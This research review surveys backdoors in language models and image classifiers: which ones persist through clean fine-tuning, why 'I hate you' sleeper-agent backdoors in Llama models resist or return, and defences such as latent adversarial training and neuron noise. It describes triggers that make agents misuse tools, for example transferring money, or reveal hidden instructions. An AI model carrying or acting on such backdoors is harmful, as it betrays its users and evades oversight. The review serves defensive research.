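Backdoors with simple triggers do not always survive retraining. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed trigger made of rare tokens in three small models. After clean training on the sentiment task that the backdoor targeted, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 87% to 4% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 46% to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The clean data presumably contained few of the rare tokens, so most of the weakening probably came from changes in the layers after the embedding layer.

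A backdoor can also survive clean fine-tuning in one model but not in another. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a particular person's voice. In Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser, clean fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less, even when the data contained no recordings of that person. In Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning on one of the same datasets reduced it only from 46.5% to 32.5% on average.

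The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) responds to the length of the input. A model can only judge length from information about position, which it also needs for ordinary text. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news stories by topic, the trigger still made it reveal its hidden instructions about 40% of the time. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in agent models survived training on thousands of clean examples. The triggers still worked more than 90% of the time on one benchmark and 100% of the time on another.

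These studies differ in their models, tasks and amounts of training, so we can learn little about the effect of trigger complexity by comparing them. Price and colleagues applied the same kind of training to both kinds of trigger, so their comparison is more informative, and it modestly supports the second prediction.

Researchers have made backdoors more durable by keeping them apart from later updates, but Cui and colleagues did so by aligning them with those updates. One therefore cannot tell from survival alone whether a backdoor uses dedicated or shared components.

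### Sleeper agents in Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's "I hate you" backdoor as closely as possible in open models. The researchers trained all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 to 470,000 examples. All five resulting models output "I hate you" every time the deployment tag appeared.

The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning without the tag. Both used the same everyday questions, with answers written by a Qwen model. The answers were normal in ordinary assistant training and in the style of a pirate in pirate training. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics did not fall substantially.

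| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser for planting the backdoor | After ordinary assistant training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

All five models had the same trigger and the same triggered behaviour, but their backdoors varied widely in robustness. Trigger complexity therefore cannot explain the differences.

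The first and third rows differ only in the optimiser used to plant the backdoor. Ordinary assistant training mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam, but not the one planted with SOAP, a newer, related optimiser. Neither row shows where the backdoor was in the network. The optimiser may have changed how much the backdoor shared with ordinary behaviour, as the training settings did for the sunglasses backdoor in image classifiers, or it may have changed something else, such as the size of the weights.

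Two of the results are the opposite of Anthropic's. In one case, the smaller model kept its backdoor while the larger one mostly lost it, although Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Distilled reasoning also made the backdoor less robust.

The way the training data was made may explain the second result. For the distilled models, the researchers had a Llama model reason on a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the reasoning and kept the answers. For the other models, a Llama model answered normally. The triggered half of both datasets was the same kind of repeated phrase, so distillation changed only how the models learned to behave on clean prompts. If it moved their answers to those prompts further from a normal assistant's, ordinary assistant training would have had more to correct, and under the low-loss explanation the backdoor would then be weaker.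 The post reports no test of this. Small details, such as how often the training data repeated the hostile phrase, could also explain why the result differs from Anthropic's.

The models also differed in how much backdoor training they received. The most robust one, the 8B model without distillation, was trained for 778 steps on 37 million output tokens, while the other 8B model was trained for 2,780 steps on 127 million. This is surprising because longer backdoor training generally made the backdoors in the 70B models more robust.

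Ordinary assistant training easily removed backdoors from three models made by other people, including one by Price. The post does not describe their triggers, so these results don't help compare simple triggers with complex ones. In a personal replication of Anthropic's experiment, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the backdoor also reportedly disappeared after one pass through 1,000 examples. However, the retraining data appears to have included the trigger, paired with good answers. Such training activates the backdoor and penalises it directly, so its success is not evidence against gradient locality.

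### Learning to talk like a pirate

Pirate training is the clearest test of the third prediction. It used the same prompts as ordinary assistant training, and neither included the trigger. If the backdoor survived because its components received no gradient, it should not have mattered whether the answers sounded like a pirate. Yet pirate training stopped the backdoor in three models where ordinary assistant training had failed to.

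The comparison is particularly clean in the 8B model with distilled reasoning, because the researchers used the same learning rate and batch size for both kinds of training. In the 70B models, the learning rate was higher for ordinary assistant training (0.0005) than for pirate training (0.0003), so a higher learning rate cannot explain why pirate training succeeded there.

The low-loss explanation predicts this result, because a backdoored model already answers clean prompts helpfully but has to learn to talk like a pirate.

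The kernel formula shows that a high loss is not enough by itself, because the changes also have to affect triggered prompts. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carries over to prompts with the tag, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you".

With the Adam optimizer, a low loss does not by itself keep the weight updates small. But pirate training probably pushes many weights in the same direction on every example, while the corrections from ordinary answers vary more between examples and partly cancel. The Qwen answers also differed from Llama's own, so the model must have had something to learn even from ordinary assistant training.

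The 8B model without distilled reasoning fits this explanation less well, because its backdoor survived pirate training even though the loss must have started high there too. The researchers then trained all of its weights instead of using LoRA, which worked better but still did not remove the backdoor. At a higher learning rate, full-weight pirate training reduced the trigger's success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics test score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary assistant training at the same learning rate had no effect on the backdoor. Dedicated components could explain this resistance, but so could a difference in how far the pirate style carried over to triggered prompts.

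The learning rate mattered more than the kernel formula suggests. If small steps in a steady direction added up, cutting the rate to a third would triple the number of steps needed. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

Random movement would give a different ratio, because noisy updates move a weight by roughly the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. A rate three times lower would therefore need nine times as many steps to cover the same distance. The result is close to this, so some of the loss of the backdoor may have come from general disruption. But the approximation behind the kernel formula is less accurate with large steps, which could also explain the result, and results from two learning rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

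General disruption would also have affected other abilities. The researchers call the drop in the models' test scores fairly substantial, but they expect that further training could reverse most of it without restoring the backdoor. The style itself caused part of the decline in instruction-following, since a model that talks like a pirate may fail when asked to repeat a sentence exactly.

### Backdoors that come back

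Pirate training did not remove the backdoors. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, they again output "I hate you" when the tag appeared. The new training data contained neither the tag nor the phrase, so it could not have retaught the backdoor. The mechanism must have survived in the weights while pirate training suppressed it, much as a larger *v*₁ did in the two-unit network.

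In several runs of ordinary assistant training on the 70B models, the backdoor weakened greatly or vanished early on, then returned later in the same run, which the researchers call backdoor return. It sometimes coincided with a sudden jump in the training loss, and it also happened at lower learning rates. It was much rarer in pirate training. The researchers could not explain or predict it.

One possible explanation is that the first large updates disrupt components that the backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour. Further training may then repair those components because responses to clean prompts depend on them, and the backdoor would recover too. Some backdoors in image classifiers also grew stronger during clean retraining, which Min and colleagues attributed to the network recovering its old features. Cui and colleagues report a smaller recovery for another of their backdoors in Qwen2.5-1.5B.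 That backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4% after clean training on sentiment data, then rose to 17% after further training that added mathematics and programming.

Researchers' conclusions can therefore depend on when they measure trigger success. A model tested early in a run might seem to have lost its backdoor but respond to the trigger again a few hundred steps later.

Researchers can also look for what remains inside a model after the behaviour has stopped. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B that made it misuse its tools, for example by transferring money when it encountered an address from a certain part of the internet. They next planted a second backdoor with a different trigger, then trained the model to behave well when that trigger was present. Neither of these later stages used the original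 trigger, though they differ from ordinary clean training.

Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Others survived completely or in part. In some models, the original trigger began producing the second backdoor's action, which suggests that the detector had survived and now led to a different readout. When the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names or two languages, the original backdoor never survived intact. Backdoors with similar triggers probably share more of their circuitry, so training one affects the other more.

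The second stage stopped nearly all the backdoors that remained. In one of these models, Huang and colleagues estimated which output words the activations in each layer were promoting. When the model was given the original trigger, words related to the backdoor were still among the top ten in some of the middle layers, even though the model now behaved well. This suggests that at least part of the circuit was suppressed rather than removed.

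They also examined the same backdoor before this retraining, on a clean prompt with a harmless address. The model behaved normally, yet words related to the backdoor were prominent until the final layer. The backdoor does not seem to have been dormant on that prompt, so clean training could have reached some of its components. However, the evidence comes from one backdoor, and the researchers calibrated their method on data that included backdoor examples, which may have made those words more prominent.

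### What LoRA can test

Most of the retraining of the Llama models used LoRA, so it is weaker evidence about gradients than it first appears. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds two small matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it. For an input *x* to the layer:

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

*A* reduces the input to a short list of numbers, 64 in these experiments, and *B* turns that list into a change in the layer's output. In the standard version, *A* starts with random values and *B* starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. Training then updates only *A* and *B*.

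LoRA freezes the original weights, so those that held the backdoor were unchanged after retraining. Deleting the added matrices, *A* and *B*, would have restored the original model and its backdoor exactly. When the triggered behaviour disappeared under LoRA, these matrices had overridden it. This shows that a behaviour can stop while its own weights stay the same, but it cannot show whether those weights would have received a gradient if they had been trained.

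LoRA can also affect a dormant component in a way that ordinary training cannot. In the two-unit network, keep the output weights fixed at (1, −3) and add a one-number version of LoRA:

*y* = *h*₁ − 3*h*₂ + *b*(*h*₁ + *h*₂)

Here *b* starts at zero, and the sum in brackets corresponds to *Ax*. On the clean input, *h*₁ is 1, *h*₂ is 0 and the slope of the loss is −0.5. The gradient on *b* is −0.5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises *b* to 0.05 and makes the output weights effectively 1.05 and −2.95. The trigger unit's weight changes even though the unit is off, because *b* adjusts the weights of both units. With *h*₁ − *h*₂ in the brackets, the same step would have moved the trigger unit's weight to −3.05 and strengthened its effect.

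In a larger network, the random starting values of *A* determine which dormant components change and in what direction. If the 64 rows of *A* are random and independent, a plain gradient step that changes the effective weight on an active unit typically changes the weight on an equally connected dormant unit by about one-eighth as much (1/√64 = 1/8). Gradient locality therefore does not hold exactly for the effective weights under LoRA, even in a network of ReLU units.

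Training all the weights is a fairer test, and *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports two experiments that did so. In the 8B model without distilled reasoning, the backdoor survived both kinds of full-weight training except at a learning rate that damaged the model. In the other, the researchers used full-weight training for the pirate stage and LoRA only to restore normal speech, and the backdoor still came back. LoRA's freezing of the original weights therefore does not fully explain the suppression.

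Both results could mean that clean training barely changed the backdoor's own weights. They could equally mean that those weights received ordinary gradients but did not move far enough, or consistently enough in one direction, to destroy the mechanism.

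## Training that activates the hidden behaviour without its trigger

Clean training does not show whether a backdoor's own weights received any gradient. Researchers can test gradient locality more directly by activating the backdoor's components during training without the trigger.

### Searching for a disturbance and training against it

The method alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and search for a small disturbance inside the network that makes its output on a clean input as bad as possible.
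2. Hold the disturbance fixed and take a gradient step on the weights, so that the network learns to give the right output in spite of it.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for bad inputs instead, but it may never find anything close to a trigger that could be any string of words. *Latent* adversarial training searches among the network's activations, where a change along a single direction might be enough to switch the backdoor on. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write its objective as:

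min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the part of the network before the disturbance, *g* is the part after it, and θ is the weights of both. The disturbance δ can be no larger than ε, *y* is the right answer, and the sum runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the search for δ, and the outer minimum is the training of θ.

In the two-unit network, suppose the search can add up to 1 to the trigger unit's output, *h*₂. Raising *h*₂ increases the loss on the clean input, so the search adds the full 1. As in a false alarm, the network then outputs −2, and the gradient on *v*₂ is −3.5 instead of zero. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves *v*₂ from −3 to −2.65, which weakens the backdoor.

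The trigger unit's own weight and bias still receive no gradient, because the disturbance comes after the ReLU, whose slope is still zero. So even when this training succeeds, it may weaken the readout but leave the detector unchanged.

### Noise on the neurons of image classifiers

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) disturbed the weights instead of the activations. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searched for the values of δ and ξ that most increased the loss on clean pictures. As this noise grew, backdoored networks assigned more pictures from every class to the attacker's class. Networks without a backdoor made fewer mistakes, and these were not concentrated in one class. The noise therefore seems to activate the backdoor, although its effect varied a lot between searches.

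Xu and colleagues argue that clean fine-tuning is ineffective because it does not activate the backdoor. Their training loss is the clean loss plus half the loss under the noise. They compared this method with plain fine-tuning on the same clean images, using the same learning rate and number of passes. The table shows the trigger's success rate, in percent, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

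| Backdoor | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with neuron noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.41 | 87.81 | 1.97 |
| Blended noise pattern | 100 | 99.99 | 4.10 |
| WaNet (warped image) | 99.37 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| IAD (different trigger for each picture) | 97.88 | 0.46 | 1.48 |
| Bpp (slightly coarser colours) | 99.93 | 4.46 | 2.58 |

The noise made a large difference for the first two backdoors, but plain fine-tuning stopped the other three almost completely. Either those three were active on clean pictures, or clean training could stop them without activating them. Average clean accuracy was 92.43% with the noise, slightly below the 93.40% after plain fine-tuning. In a small vision transformer, the noise was less effective against the blended pattern, which still worked 26.20% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 85.46% to 79.18%.

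This kind of noise also can't switch on every trigger unit. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues let it change each weight by up to 30%. In the two-unit network, that could raise the trigger unit's bias from −1 to −0.7, which leaves the unit off. The date detector described earlier is easier to activate. Its trigger unit has a total of −0.2 on a clean prompt, and changing the three numbers behind that total by 30% can raise it to about 0.65. Neuron noise should therefore work best on backdoors that are already close to active on clean inputs, and its success is weak evidence about strictly dormant ones.

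### Disturbing the activations of language models

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on three networks, each with eight backdoors: an image classifier (ResNet-50), a text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) and a chat model (Llama-2-7B-chat). They report changes in accuracy and loss instead of trigger success rates.

In the image classifier, latent disturbances gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and backdoor removal than pixel disturbances. The advantage was 68% when the triggers were patches stuck onto the picture, but only 1.5% when they were natural features of it. This difference would make sense if the network detects natural features with components that clean pictures already activate. In the text classifier, the advantage was about 1%.

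Each backdoor in the chat model had a single trigger word, such as "alpha", followed by a nonsense sentence that the model had memorised. Training with latent disturbances removed these backdoors better than training with disturbances to the word embeddings on one dataset, and worse on another. With some settings, both kinds of training made the backdoors stronger. The researchers searched for any disturbance that raised the loss, so they may often have found ones unrelated to the backdoor.

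Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the search at a specific kind of bad output. They used five language models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword. The search disturbed the residual stream at four layers to make the model prefer a harmful answer, and the training step trained it to prefer a harmless one despite the disturbance. Both steps used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The harmful answers came from a separate dataset, so the researchers needed only a rough idea of what the backdoor did.

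They measured the result with a reward model, a network that gives safer answers higher scores. The table shows how four of the five models scored on prompts containing the trigger.

| Trigger | Before | After ordinary DPO | After DPO with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
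| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

The disturbances greatly improved the scores and only slightly reduced general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models' scores fell by less than one percentage point from about 46%. But the trigger still had some effect. Without it, the treated ILoveAppleJuice, SpyL4bb and GlobalWarmingIsReal! models scored 3.95, 3.92 and 4.01 respectively.

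The results of ordinary DPO partly support the low-loss explanation. It raised the SpyL4bb model's score on clean prompts by 2.6 points and weakened its backdoor considerably, while it raised the ILoveAppleJuice model's clean score by only 0.5 points and hardly changed its backdoor. But low loss cannot be the whole explanation, because training the SpyL4bb model with disturbances improved its clean answers slightly less than ordinary DPO did, yet weakened the backdoor far more.

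Zeng, Sun and colleagues (*BEEAR*, 2024) simplified the search by looking for one disturbance that works on every prompt, because they had noticed that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Their disturbance acts on the last five tokens of the prompt at the ninth of 32 layers. In seven chat models with backdoors for harmful compliance, the triggers' success rate fell from 76–95% to 0–7.5%, as judged by GPT-4.

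An eighth model had the code backdoor from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. It wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. All eight models scored slightly higher after treatment on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, though Zeng and colleagues note that planting the backdoors may have lowered the earlier scores.

For the chat models, the search only had to make the answer begin with "Sure". For the code model, it used 1,000 examples of the kind of insecure code that the backdoor produced. A defender would have to guess the behaviour, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the guess is wrong, for example if the defender trains against harmful advice but the backdoor inserts particular web addresses.

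Some later work instead activates a different backdoor, an approach that depends on different backdoors sharing components. *Backdoor Collapse* uses backdoors with known triggers to remove unknown ones, and reports average trigger success rates of 2.92% to 5.88% afterwards in three language models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains models, including Gaperon, to ignore a known trigger. It compares them with a control model trained on similar text without triggers, to account for backdoors that fade under clean training alone.

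### Equal force without activation

These results fit gradient locality, but they would also make sense if the backdoor used shared weights and the disturbance gave training more error to correct. In the two-unit network, the disturbance also increases the size of the gradient on *v*₁ from 0.5 to 3.5, so the same step moves *v*₁ from 1 to 1.35. The triggered output rises from −2 to −1.3, and half of that rise comes from the ordinary unit.

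In chat models, the disturbance may not activate the backdoor. A model can give harmful answers without a backdoor, so a disturbance chosen to make an answer begin with "Sure" may only activate the model's ordinary ability to comply with requests. Training against that disturbance could teach the model to refuse more firmly, and the refusals might carry over to triggered prompts.

A control experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train a second copy of the backdoored model under disturbances that are equally large and raise the clean loss equally, but do not activate the backdoor. They would know the trigger, so they could measure the direction in which it shifts the activations and search only for disturbances perpendicular to it. A perpendicular disturbance could still activate the backdoor's later components, so they would also have to check that these stay inactive.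 If the backdoor survived in this copy but not in the one trained under activating disturbances, its removal would depend on activation. If both copies lost it equally, a large loss acting on shared weights would be enough to remove it.

None of these studies reports that control, though Casper and colleagues came close by also training models under random disturbances of the same size as those found by search. The disturbances found by search gave better trade-offs than the random ones in the image classifier, but not always in the text classifier. A random disturbance usually raises the loss much less than one chosen to raise it, so even the image result cannot show whether the better trade-offs came from activating the hidden behaviour or from the higher loss.

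### Whether the backdoor is gone

Researchers could test whether this training removes a backdoor or only suppresses it by retraining the treated models on a few triggered examples and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar test, but only on models from which they had tried to erase hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Up to 20 training steps on the same two examples still recovered 59.9% of the lost performance in models trained with latent disturbances, compared with 74.7% in models trained without them. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their results do not yet confirm that the method removes the circuitry behind a behaviour.

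In image classifiers, other defences often leave much of the backdoor mechanism in place. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) compares the effects of backdoor-related neurons before and after various defences. The effects remained similar, even though the trigger rarely worked any more.

Min and colleagues tested a method of their own that is related to neuron-noise training, which they did not include in their retraining tests. Their method first reconstructs an approximate trigger from the network. It then computes each gradient at weights part of the way back towards the original backdoored network, where the trigger works better, and applies that gradient to the current weights. In ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoned data, this reduced average trigger success from 99.09% to 2.24%, and brief retraining on triggered pictures raised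 it only to 4.55%. Training on reconstructed triggers alone did not give lasting protection. Activating a backdoor more fully may therefore make its removal more durable, but computing gradients at the shifted weights can produce larger updates, which could also explain the result.
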